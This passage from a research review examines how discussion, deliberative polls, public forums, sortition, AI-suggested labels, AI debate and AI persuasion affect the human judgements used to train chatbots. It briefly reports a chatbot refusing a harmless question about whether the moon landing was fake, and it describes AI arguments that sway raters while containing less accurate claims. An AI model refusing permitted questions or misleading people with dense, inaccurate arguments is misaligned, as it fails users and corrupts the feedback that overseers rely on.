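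Without such a standard, researchers can't tell from the final labels why agreement rose. Suppose two people think a review is sarcastic and a third doesn't, and after ten minutes of discussion all three call it sarcastic. The third may have missed a joke that the others pointed out, or may have been right and got tired of arguing. The review may also be one that sensible people read in two ways, in which case nobody was wrong before and the agreed label hides the ambiguity.

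People's answers can converge for reasons that have little to do with the item. In Zhu and colleagues' chess project, 12 trainees who were learning to classify chat messages matched the reference labels 65% of the time at first and 92% after they had seen those labels. The researchers warn that the 92% shows how responsive the trainees were, not how well they would agree independently. *MAFALDA* (2023), a dataset of fallacious arguments, cites a study of propaganda in which a reconciliation step raised an index of agreement from 0.26 to 0.60. *MAFALDA* itself instead accepts several alternative labels for the same passage.

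Consistency is also a poor substitute for accuracy. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online juries for similar cases under new pseudonyms, so that members wouldn't realise they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the majority's initial view. A jury with a biased majority could therefore make the same biased decision repeatedly. Opinions also converge on questions that have no correct answer. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), discussion brought the most extreme opinions in each group closer together in every condition.

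Discussion can considerably distort a reward model if it leads raters to conform. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A and the other 40 prefer answer B because their tastes differ. A model fitted to these labels would score A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If discussion persuades 30 of the 40 to go along with the majority, the gap grows to ln(90/10), or about 2.2. The model would then predict that nine in ten users prefer A, although only six in ten users who never joined a discussion do.

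In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text came from a model that reasons before answering and the other from a model that doesn't. One person preferred the reasoning model's text 80% of the time and another only 36.7% of the time. A protocol that made these two agree would remove useful evidence of how much tastes in AI writing vary.

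Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this complaint in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling. They argue that developers routinely treat disagreement as noise when it often reflects differences in people's lives, and that workers with insecure jobs give the answers they think the client wants to avoid losing pay. These workers might also read a request to discuss an unusual rating as a warning. But the criticism goes too far if it is used to protect every dissenting label, since some dissenters have misread the rules. A procedure like Schaekermann and colleagues', with private final answers and an "irresolvable" option, at least lets people correct a mistake without forcing them to abandon a view.

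### What discussion costs

Pay in these experiments ranged from a few cents to about two dollars per person for each item discussed, and the workflows produced different things:

| Workflow | Work | Approximate pay |
|---|---|---|
| Drapeau and colleagues | One worker assesses, justifies and reconsiders one sentence | 15 cents, plus up to 10 cents in bonuses |
| *Cicero* | Two workers argue about one sentence | $1.00 for the pair |
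| Schaekermann and colleagues | Three workers take one disputed text through four stages | at least $1.80 for the group, plus bonuses |
| Chen and Zhang | Twenty workers discuss disputed items for an hour each | $400 for five or six guidelines, plus bonuses |

The third figure assumes that all ten of a worker's texts were in dispute. If fewer were, the cost per disputed text would be higher. None of the figures includes the researchers' time. The first three studies set a target wage of only about $6 or $7 an hour or paid by the task at similar rates.

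A live discussion in *Cicero* took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading one counterargument. If 225 seconds is the time each person spent, workers argued for roughly 22 minutes per additional right answer. One-shot arguments took about two and a half minutes for each, not counting the time spent writing them. But one-shot arguments stopped producing improvements sooner, and in the team's simulations, adding more workers to MicroTalk did not make it as accurate as live discussion.

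A large developer could plausibly afford such discussions. If a fifth of the pairs in a dataset of 40,000 were in dispute, and two raters spent 225 seconds discussing each, the discussions would take 1,000 hours of paid time. At the chess study's rate of 21 person-minutes per problem, they would take 2,800 hours. The cost would be higher than these hours at $7 each, because specialist raters earn far more than that and two long chatbot answers take longer to read than one sentence. Scheduling might be a bigger problem than pay, since live discussion requires people who disagree to be online together, and 13% of Schaekermann and colleagues' workers left after the first stage.

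Developers can't easily save money by asking raters which items will be contentious. Workers predicted disagreement with 61% accuracy on the factual task, somewhat better than chance, but did no better than chance on sarcasm. Collecting two or three independent ratings first is a safer way to find disputes, though it would miss any error that all the raters share.

### Preferences between AI answers

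No published controlled trial appears to have tested whether discussion improves people's choices between pairs of AI answers. The labelling experiments are the best available substitute, and they apply most directly when one answer breaks a written rule or makes a claim a rater can check. They are much weaker evidence about which of two accurate answers is kinder or more interesting, because none measured accuracy on such a question.

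A trial on preferences would need a comparison group that rates the same pairs twice without discussing them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side only 68% of the time after three days, so without that group researchers could mistake ordinary inconsistency for an effect of discussion. If 32% of choices changed on a second rating without discussion and 42% changed after discussion, researchers would need about 360 choices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. In practice they would need more, because people in the same discussion influence one another. A third group should see that others disagree but not why, as in Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment.

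The trial would also need to mix pairs with a known flaw, such as the wrong dose in the paracetamol example, with pairs that differ only in style. Researchers could count corrections and new mistakes on the flawed pairs, and measure how far opinions converged on the others, where there was nothing to correct. The non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues discuss complicate this, because a rater with no prior opinion may adopt the first one they hear, and the change would look like persuasion.

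Some of the material for a cheap version of such an experiment already exists in HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues collected written reasons for that dataset but used only the three closest scores for each pair. When a fourth or fifth rater disagreed, the other raters never read that person's reason. Researchers could show them that reason and ask whether they wanted to change their scores, which is essentially MicroTalk's Reconsider task. If someone then checked the facts, the researchers would learn how often the outlier had noticed something the others had missed.

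## Public deliberations and opinion change

Many disputes about chatbot answers have no official rule to settle them. Whether a chatbot should seem human, or use what it remembers from old conversations, depends partly on how the system works and partly on what people want. Developers tend to decide these questions in the guidelines they write for raters. Political scientists have organised public discussions of similar questions since the 1990s, mostly about government policy, and AI companies have more recently sponsored several about chatbots.

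Public deliberations are longer and more carefully organised than the discussions in crowd work, but their results are harder to interpret because there is usually no right answer to check the final opinions against.

### How a deliberative poll works

An ordinary opinion poll records what people think about a subject they may never have considered. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had learned about the subject and discussed it.

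Organisers start with a random sample of the population, or as close to one as they can recruit, and give everyone the same questionnaire. Those who attend the event, which often lasts a weekend, get briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. Organisers divide them at random into small moderated groups, which don't have to reach a verdict. Each group also drafts questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in front of all the participants. Afterwards, participants fill in the questionnaire again.

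Software moderates discussions on Stanford University's online platform. It gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, manages the queue, prompts people who haven't spoken and steps in when someone is uncivil.

Some organisers also give both questionnaires to a control group that doesn't attend. This is important because people's answers shift between surveys even when nobody has tried to inform or persuade them.

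### Learning, changing and ordering opinions

Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell reported in 2002 on the first British deliberative poll, on crime, held in Manchester in 1994. Participants learned facts about crime, and many changed their views. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. Whether prison is effective is largely a question of fact, so those who changed their minds may have given up a false belief. But experts disagree about the answer, and participants may instead have absorbed the outlook of the speakers they heard.

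Discussion may also change how people's preferences fit together. Suppose three people rank a blunt, a neutral and a warm chatbot:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blunt | neutral | warm |
| 2 | neutral | warm | blunt |
| 3 | warm | blunt | neutral |

Two of the three people prefer blunt to neutral, two prefer neutral to warm, and two prefer warm to blunt, so the majority's preferences are circular, which a reward model can't represent. The cycle arises because Person 3 ranks neutral, the middle option, last. If Person 3 switched to warm, neutral, blunt, the options could be placed on a line from blunt to warm, with each person liking options less the further they are from their favourite. A majority would then prefer neutral to each of the other two.

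Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that participants in deliberative polls moved closer to this pattern, especially on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally agree more about which option was best. Discussion could therefore make a group's preferences easier for a reward model to represent without removing disagreement. This would not necessarily mean that anyone had corrected an error, because Person 3 may have had a good reason to dislike a neutral chatbot, such as finding it bland.

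### Polarisation and domination

Cass Sunstein's law of group polarisation predicts that discussion pushes a group further in the direction its members already lean. Sunstein's two main explanations are that members hear more arguments for the favoured side and that they adjust their positions so that the others will think well of them.

In 2022 Luskin and three colleagues looked for three effects in the small groups of 21 deliberative polls. Homogenisation means that members' opinions become more alike. Polarisation means that a group's average opinion moves towards the nearer end of the scale. Domination means that the average moves towards the views of socially advantaged members, such as men or people with more education. A single shift can count as more than one of these. For example, if a group has equal numbers of men and women, and the men initially average 7 out of 10 and the women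 5, a rise in the group's average from 6 to 6.5 is both polarisation and domination.

Across about 2,600 combinations of group and issue, Luskin and colleagues found no strong or routine convergence, polarization or domination by the advantaged. Opinions converged slightly, and average opinions tended to move slightly towards the middle and away from the views of the advantaged.

The polls' design may explain why their results differ from Sunstein's prediction, which applies most directly to like-minded people talking among themselves. Deliberative polls mix people at random, supply arguments for both sides and let everyone answer separately at the end. The mock juries that raised dollar awards after discussion had no briefing of this kind and had to agree on a single figure. Because the polls combine these safeguards, their results can't show which one matters most. *Beyond Polarization*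 (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarisation that found roughly equal numbers reporting increases and decreases. A developer who recruits similar raters and asks them to agree would be closer to Sunstein's case than to Fishkin's.

### Whether people change places

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether people also change places with one another. If everyone's support for a proposal rises by two points, the average changes, but the strongest supporter is still the strongest supporter. The researchers measured reshuffling with Kendall's τ, which compares each pair of participants before and after:

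τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Four people make six pairs. If five pairs keep their order and one reverses, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A lower τ means more pairs reversed.

The researchers applied this to two forums that Meta ran with Stanford. In 2022, 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed safety in virtual worlds, and in 2023, 1,529 people from four countries discussed chatbots. Participants reshuffled more than the control group on 97% of questions in the 2022 forum and 93% in the 2023 forum. In 2023, the median τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls.

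The effect was consistent but small. About 34% of pairs reversed their order among participants, compared with about 31% among controls, who had only answered the same questions twice. Most of the reversals would probably have happened without any discussion.

Goyal and colleagues take the extra reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered instead of drifting towards the average. This is too generous, because less careful answers at the end of a long event would also lower τ, as would conformity within small groups. Suppose Alice starts at 6 in a group that favours 2, and Bob starts at 5 in a group that favours 9. If each moves halfway towards their own group, Alice ends at 4 and Bob at 7. Their order has reversed, though neither responded to an argument.

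The control groups also help explain the slight convergence in other polls. In 2022, the variance of opinions fell among controls on 97% of questions, with a median fall of 6.8%. Among participants, the median fall was only 4.0%, and variance rose on 39% of questions. Without the controls, the 4.0% fall could have seemed to show that discussion makes people more alike. In the 2023 forum, however, participants converged somewhat more than controls (a median fall of 9.3% against 5.8%).

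People with extreme opinions tend to give more moderate answers when asked again, even without discussion. Goyal and colleagues measured this as the correlation between a person's first answer and their later change, with the sign reversed. If everyone answered at random both times, the result would be about 0.71. In 2023 it was 0.564 for participants and 0.526 for controls, so discussion seems to have softened extreme views only a little.

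### What the transcripts add

For a third event, in 2021, the researchers could match what people said in each group to how its members' opinions changed. The 617 participants, from 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions, discussed proposals such as a wealth tax and electing the president by popular vote. Language models labelled each of 6,232 statements by whether it supported the proposal, whether it included examples or anecdotes, and whether it added something new.

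Support in the discussion strongly predicted opinion change. Where the average statement was one point more supportive (on a 0–2 scale), the group's average opinion shifted 1.6 points further towards support (on a 0–10 scale). Even people who said nothing about a proposal shifted by about 1.2 points. The link was stronger where speakers gave more examples or anecdotes, but raising new points had no detectable effect.

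If these groups had worked mainly by sharing facts that only one member knew, new points should have mattered. Still, the labels are a crude measure of information. The "justification" label also counted examples without checking whether they were true, so a vivid false story would have scored well. There was no control group, and participants already persuaded by the briefing may then have spoken in favour. The results are consistent both with people learning from good reasons and with people following the opinion they heard most often.

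### The community forums on chatbots

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 forum in detail. The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, along with 1,108 controls. Each country held a separate deliberation over one weekend in October, using Stanford's online platform. Participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, with background material and arguments on both sides.

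On some proposals, opinion moved the same way in every country, while on others the countries diverged:

| Share in favour, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
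| Design chatbots to be humanlike | 48% → 48% | 42% → 40% | 38% → 54% | 39% → 43% |
| Let informed users use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 38% → 38% | 26% → 37% | 30% → 37% | 37% → 37% |

The first two rows suggest that participants came to care more about consent, or noticed that a convenient feature could operate without it. The third row is harder to explain as the correction of a shared mistake. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support for humanlike chatbots rose by 0.78 in Spain and fell by 0.43 in Germany, although participants in both countries discussed the same proposals. They may have started with different false beliefs in each country, but they may also have had different values or heard different people speak.

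Participants did learn something. The share who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it presents invented material as fact rose from 40% to 60% in Germany, 34% to 50% in the United States, 29% to 46% in Spain and 25% to 33% in Brazil. The briefing material contained the answer, so the many participants who still didn't know it had evidently missed or forgotten it. Brazilian participants did slightly worse afterwards on another question, about how chatbots work.

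On questions with a single right answer, the gains came with fewer "don't know" responses. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants had mostly acquired new knowledge and were not necessarily replacing misinformation. In the paracetamol example, this suggests that deliberation could help Ben, who didn't know the dose limit, but it is weaker evidence that deliberation could correct Clara, who was sure of the wrong one.

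Some changes in opinion may also have come from people who had no opinion before. In Germany, the share who agreed that chatbots meant for information should prioritise consistent and predictable answers rose from 63% to 75%. "Don't know" fell from 14% to 3%, while disagreement hardly changed. These totals don't show who changed their answer, but the simplest explanation is that many of the new supporters had not held a view before. If so, the forum led these people to form opinions rather than correcting errors in opinions they already held.

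### What the control groups can rule out

The controls answered both questionnaires but received no briefing and joined no discussion. Comparing how much each group changed helps to rule out other causes, such as events in the news or answering the same survey twice. In Brazil, support for using conversations without telling the user fell about 1.1 points further among participants than among controls. Participants' ratings changed significantly more or less than controls' on seven of the 36 proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. Chance alone would produce about two per country at the usual significance threshold, so the forum did change opinions, though not on most proposals.

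Stanford's researchers treat opinions that stay the same after a forum as considered judgements, since participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable if a participant weighed those arguments, but someone who ignored them would look the same in the survey.

The comparison is less reliable in Germany, where participants and controls had significantly different opinions on 13 of the 36 proposals before deliberation. The largest German effect was a 1.0-point rise, relative to controls, in support for drawing information mainly from the user's national organisations. But participants had started 0.7 points below the controls on that proposal, so part of the rise may just have closed an accidental gap. In all four countries, only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, whereas 74% of controls completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend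 at the forum may respond to new information differently from the controls, who only had to complete surveys.

Even a perfect comparison with these controls would measure the effect of the whole event, without separating the effects of the briefing, the experts, the other participants and the practical experience that some people gained. In the United States, for example, the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two questionnaires. Some of the new users may have changed their minds because they had tried a chatbot.

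To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers would need another group that received the briefing and heard the experts but did not meet in small groups. To identify corrections, they would also need some questions with known answers. Corrected information would be a good explanation if people who learned a fact then changed their opinion in the direction the fact supports, while equally attentive people who already knew it did not. For a question like how humanlike a chatbot should be, researchers could show that a relevant belief had become more accurate, but not that the final opinion was correct.

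### From the forums to the product

It's not clear how far these results have influenced Meta's models. Meta's announcement, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), presents the forum as a discussion of principles that chatbots could reflect, and says the company published the results so that others could use them too. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to bring "democratic inputs into our system". No public account appears to describe a model that Meta trained on the results.

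Meta continued the programme with a forum on AI agents in October 2024. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how proactive, personalised and humanlike these agents should be. Another 1,033 people served as controls.

### Discussing actual chatbot answers

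The forums asked about general policies, whereas raters judge particular answers. *STELA*, a Google DeepMind project by Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), was closer to rating work. The researchers held eight online discussions between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, African Americans, Latinas and Latinos, and Southeast Asians. Each discussion had four to six participants from a single group.

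Participants read six to nine chatbot conversations alone, rated how appropriate each was on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. The researchers had chosen conversations that were neither clearly harmless nor very offensive. A professional moderator then led a 90-minute discussion, and participants privately rated each conversation again after discussing it.

Participants rated AI answers before and after discussion, which is very close to what a developer would want to measure. But the article concentrates on the rules that came out of the discussions and does not report how the ratings changed, so it is unclear whether participants corrected errors, converged or kept their original ratings.

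The discussions raised considerations that a quick rating could miss. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot answered that five years as a software engineer meant the user was no longer considered underprivileged. One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Another worried that a hasty answer might discourage a person from applying. A rater who had noticed only that the reply was confident and relevant could change their judgement after hearing either point.

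In another conversation, the chatbot attributed the small number of African Americans in the technology industry to unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this partly correct but said that state administrations didn't provide the same services to Black schools. Discussion is supposed to supply missing information in this way, but the group would still have needed to check the claim.

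Two researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and outside specialists checked whether the rules reflected what participants had said. Compared with rules that developers had written for three AI models, the new ones emphasized impartiality more and avoiding harm less. This difference doesn't show that the developers had made a mistake, because Bergman and colleagues had selected conversations about sensitive topics, and participants neither wrote the rules nor had to agree on them. A separate legal and human rights review also found tensions between what participants wanted and what experts thought acceptable.

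Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the rules. They leave open whether raters could apply the rules consistently and whether the rules would reduce harm more than rules written by developers.

### Voting on rules without discussion

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used public input to train a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for the training. Participants used Polis, a website where they could submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on them, but could not reply to one another. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, irrelevant suggestions and other unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained.

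The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers then estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with it, and multiplied the two probabilities to get a score. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller agree with a statement. Overall support is 80%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.48. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

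This method protects a minority from being outvoted, but it can't correct a mistake that both groups share. Participants also didn't have to decide what the chatbot should do when two popular principles conflict. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. In a deliberative poll, a moderator could have asked people to discuss them.

Live discussion might also have saved some rejected proposals. The researchers removed a statement that the chatbot should report illegal activity, because it had no way to do so. An expert could have explained this limitation, and participants could then have decided what they wanted the chatbot to say instead. But separate voting reduces the risk that a forceful speaker sways everyone else.

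Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's standard constitution. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When a user asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard one refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. The comparison also can't show what discussion would have added, because nobody trained a model on principles that people had discussed.

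### Who takes part

A group can deliberate well and still be a poor sample of the public. Suppose 70% of a firm's raters are young and 30% are old, while the population is evenly split. If 80% of young people and 40% of old people prefer answer A, then 68% of the raters will choose it, compared with 60% of the population. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a score gap of ln(68/32), or about 0.75, instead of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. This is measurement bias, and discussion among the same raters can't add the old people missing from the sample.

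The community forums reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. YouGov drew on panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, and only about a third of those it interviewed said they were interested in attending. About 9% eventually took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and checked that participants' initial opinions resembled those of controls. But the controls had also expressed interest, so this check could not detect differences between people who volunteered and those who didn't.

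Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery designed to produce a group that resembles the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition to existing preference data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They drew from 1,394 PRISM raters, with quotas to match American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education, ethnicity and religion. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. Their method chose the lottery that maximized the lowest chance of selection among the raters, then the next lowest, and so on.

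They tried two ways of using the lottery. The "hard" method draws one panel and trains only on its members' ratings. The "soft" method keeps everyone's ratings but weights each rater by their chance of selection. Suppose a pool has four young raters and one old rater, and every panel must contain one young and one old rater. Each young rater has a one-in-four chance of selection, and the old rater is certain to be chosen. Under the soft method, the four young raters have a combined weight of 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as the old rater.

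If L is the model's average error on one rater's comparisons, π is that rater's chance of selection and k is the panel's size, the soft method minimises

(1/k) × the sum of π × L over all raters.

The hard method minimises this on average over many draws. In the example, k is 2, so young and old opinion each contribute half.

Sana and colleagues trained small versions of Llama, Meta's openly available language models, and had another AI model judge their answers against the public constitution from Huang and colleagues' project. At the largest model size, the hard-panel model won 62% of comparisons against the model trained on all raters equally. The soft-weighted model won only 52%, a small but statistically significant advantage.

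Better representation alone cannot easily explain why the hard panel did so much better, since the two methods have the same objective on average. The researchers drew only one panel for training, so they may have been lucky with its members. A model may also learn a clearer pattern from 145 people than from 1,394 who disagree in more ways. Extra repetition of the hard panel's data is an unlikely explanation, because the models ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened training for that panel.

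Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, because Sana and colleagues matched American demographics without requiring American raters. A religious, married British rater could fill a quota without sharing the political views of an American with the same characteristics. Quotas and weights can correct only for differences recorded in the data. They also reproduce errors that are common in the population. If a third of adults wrongly believe that six grams of paracetamol is safe, about a third of a representative panel will probably believe it too.

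## Deliberation with arguments written by AI

If a third of a panel wrongly believes that six grams of paracetamol is safe, a language model can correct them far more cheaply than a live discussion partner can. Models can write arguments for raters to read, suggest labels, draft a statement for a group or stand in for members of a discussion. One sentence giving the limit as four grams could correct the mistaken raters, but a model that gives it as six could mislead every rater who consults it, including those who knew the right answer.

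### Reasons for and against an answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how much a short written argument can change a judgement. They used 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each of two answers, the accepted one and a wrong one. Crowd workers then read one or both arguments about an answer and rated how plausible it was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

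| What raters read | Social questions: accepted answer | Social questions: wrong answer | General questions: accepted answer | General questions: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Case for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Case against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an accepted answer had the largest effect, lowering its rating by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Arguments for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. Oddly, arguments for an accepted answer also lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers may infer that it is only plausible.

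Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between people's ratings of accepted and wrong answers. On the social questions, people who read no argument rated the accepted answers 1.8 points higher than the wrong ones, while people who read both sides rated them only 1.0 point higher. Reading both sides therefore made people worse at telling accepted answers from wrong ones, at least when judged by what most people think.

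However, these arguments contained no new evidence and only described circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely, such as having to share a bedroom. Some raters may have been right to lower their ratings, and those who already had good common sense had little to learn. A rater who doesn't know a drug's dose limit has more to gain from an argument, but is also less able to tell whether it is sound.

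### Suggested labels

People often adopt a suggested label even when it comes with no reasons. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowd workers to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations, many of them about vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. The majority of five workers applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen when they saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions.

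The suggestions would have changed what a researcher concluded about the community. Without suggestions, workers marked only 4 of 200 excerpts as showing that someone based vaccine decisions on data. With suggestions, they marked 19. Either count could be wrong, because people can reasonably interpret these excerpts differently. Agreement among the assisted workers is poor evidence for the higher count, since they had all seen the same suggestions.

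The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues scored the model against the workers' labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary labels. Its average score was 0.47 against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 against the assisted workers' labels. The assisted workers felt more confident but took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for the others, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about the suggestions.

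Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to do a task with right answers, checking greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants thought an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of the errors they could detect only by understanding the rules for which figures counted.

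A rater could probably spot a suggestion that misquotes the paracetamol leaflet, but might well miss one that quotes it correctly and then applies the adult limit to a child. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

### Two models argue and a person decides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and co-workers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. Two models defend opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge picks the winner. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge might recognise a flaw they would not have found alone. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong.

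In the best-known early result, from Akbir Khan and co-workers in 2024, human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't see, while AI debaters could read and quote the text. Software marked the quotations that appeared in the text. Judges were right 88% of the time after debates, compared with 60% for people who had no help. The quotations supplied facts the judges lacked, and the marks let them reject invented ones, although a real quotation can still mislead out of context.

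In another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and co-workers, weaker language models judged the debates. Debate worked less well when the debaters had no hidden text to quote, and in those cases it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) moved to questions on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether specific claims were true. The correct answers came from scientific articles. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single adviser used for comparison. It could cite reference sources, and judges could ask questions between rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

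The newest trial, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed the hidden sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

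Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs even though judges couldn't check quotations against a source. But 57.6% is only slightly better than chance, and far below the 88% in the 2024 experiment. Being able to check quotations plausibly explains much of the difference, though the two experiments also used different questions, models and judges.

Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss the debate afterwards in small groups. The discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Combining separate votes did better, with the accuracy of group decisions rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Majority rule alone could account for much of that gain. In groups of three, it would turn a rise in individual accuracy from 46% to 60% into a rise in group accuracy from 44% to 65%.

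Developers could save more money by using AI judges, but debate helped these judges less reliably. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

### From scattered mistakes to a shared one

Rahman and colleagues' single adviser did not help on average because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Its effect on individual judges was large:

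| Judge's first answer | Right after an adviser argued for the right answer | Right after an adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 49% |
| Wrong | 75% | 19% |

Three-quarters of the judges who started out wrong changed to the right answer after hearing a correct adviser, and about half of those who started out right changed to a wrong answer after hearing an incorrect one. If 61% of judges start out right, these rates imply that 84% will be right after hearing a correct adviser and 37% after hearing an incorrect one. An adviser that was right nine times in ten would bring average accuracy to about 79%, compared with the 70% that judges reached after debate. On this evidence, a single good adviser could be more useful than a balanced debate.

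If every rater followed the same AI adviser, its mistakes would affect all of them at once. Suppose 25 raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead follow an adviser that is right 90% of the time, each rater becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, because all the raters are wrong whenever the adviser is.

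The comparison has a different result if most raters already share a mistake. When 20 of the 25 believe in the six-gram limit, the majority is already wrong, and an adviser that states the right dose can only improve it. An AI adviser is therefore most valuable on questions where people tend to make the same mistake and the AI doesn't. A developer can identify such questions only by checking a sample of answers against another source.

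Beck and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2010 study by Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot, in which people's errors were more systematic when they corrected a machine's labels than when they labelled from scratch. A reward model trained on the corrected labels would learn the machine's mistakes as though they were human preferences.

### How strongly AI can persuade

An adviser can be convincing without being right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues for about eight hours, shifted opinions 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than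 three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

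*Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, from the London School of Economics, reports that researchers checked nearly half a million claims made by chatbots in political conversations. The most persuasive arguments were full of facts and evidence, but the more information they contained, the less accurate they tended to be. A rater who reads 300 words of claims for each comparison has little chance of checking them all.

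Facts can also correct false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was much weaker when the AI was told to persuade people without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When the AI was not told to persuade and simply provided facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points. A well-informed AI could plausibly correct Clara in the same way.

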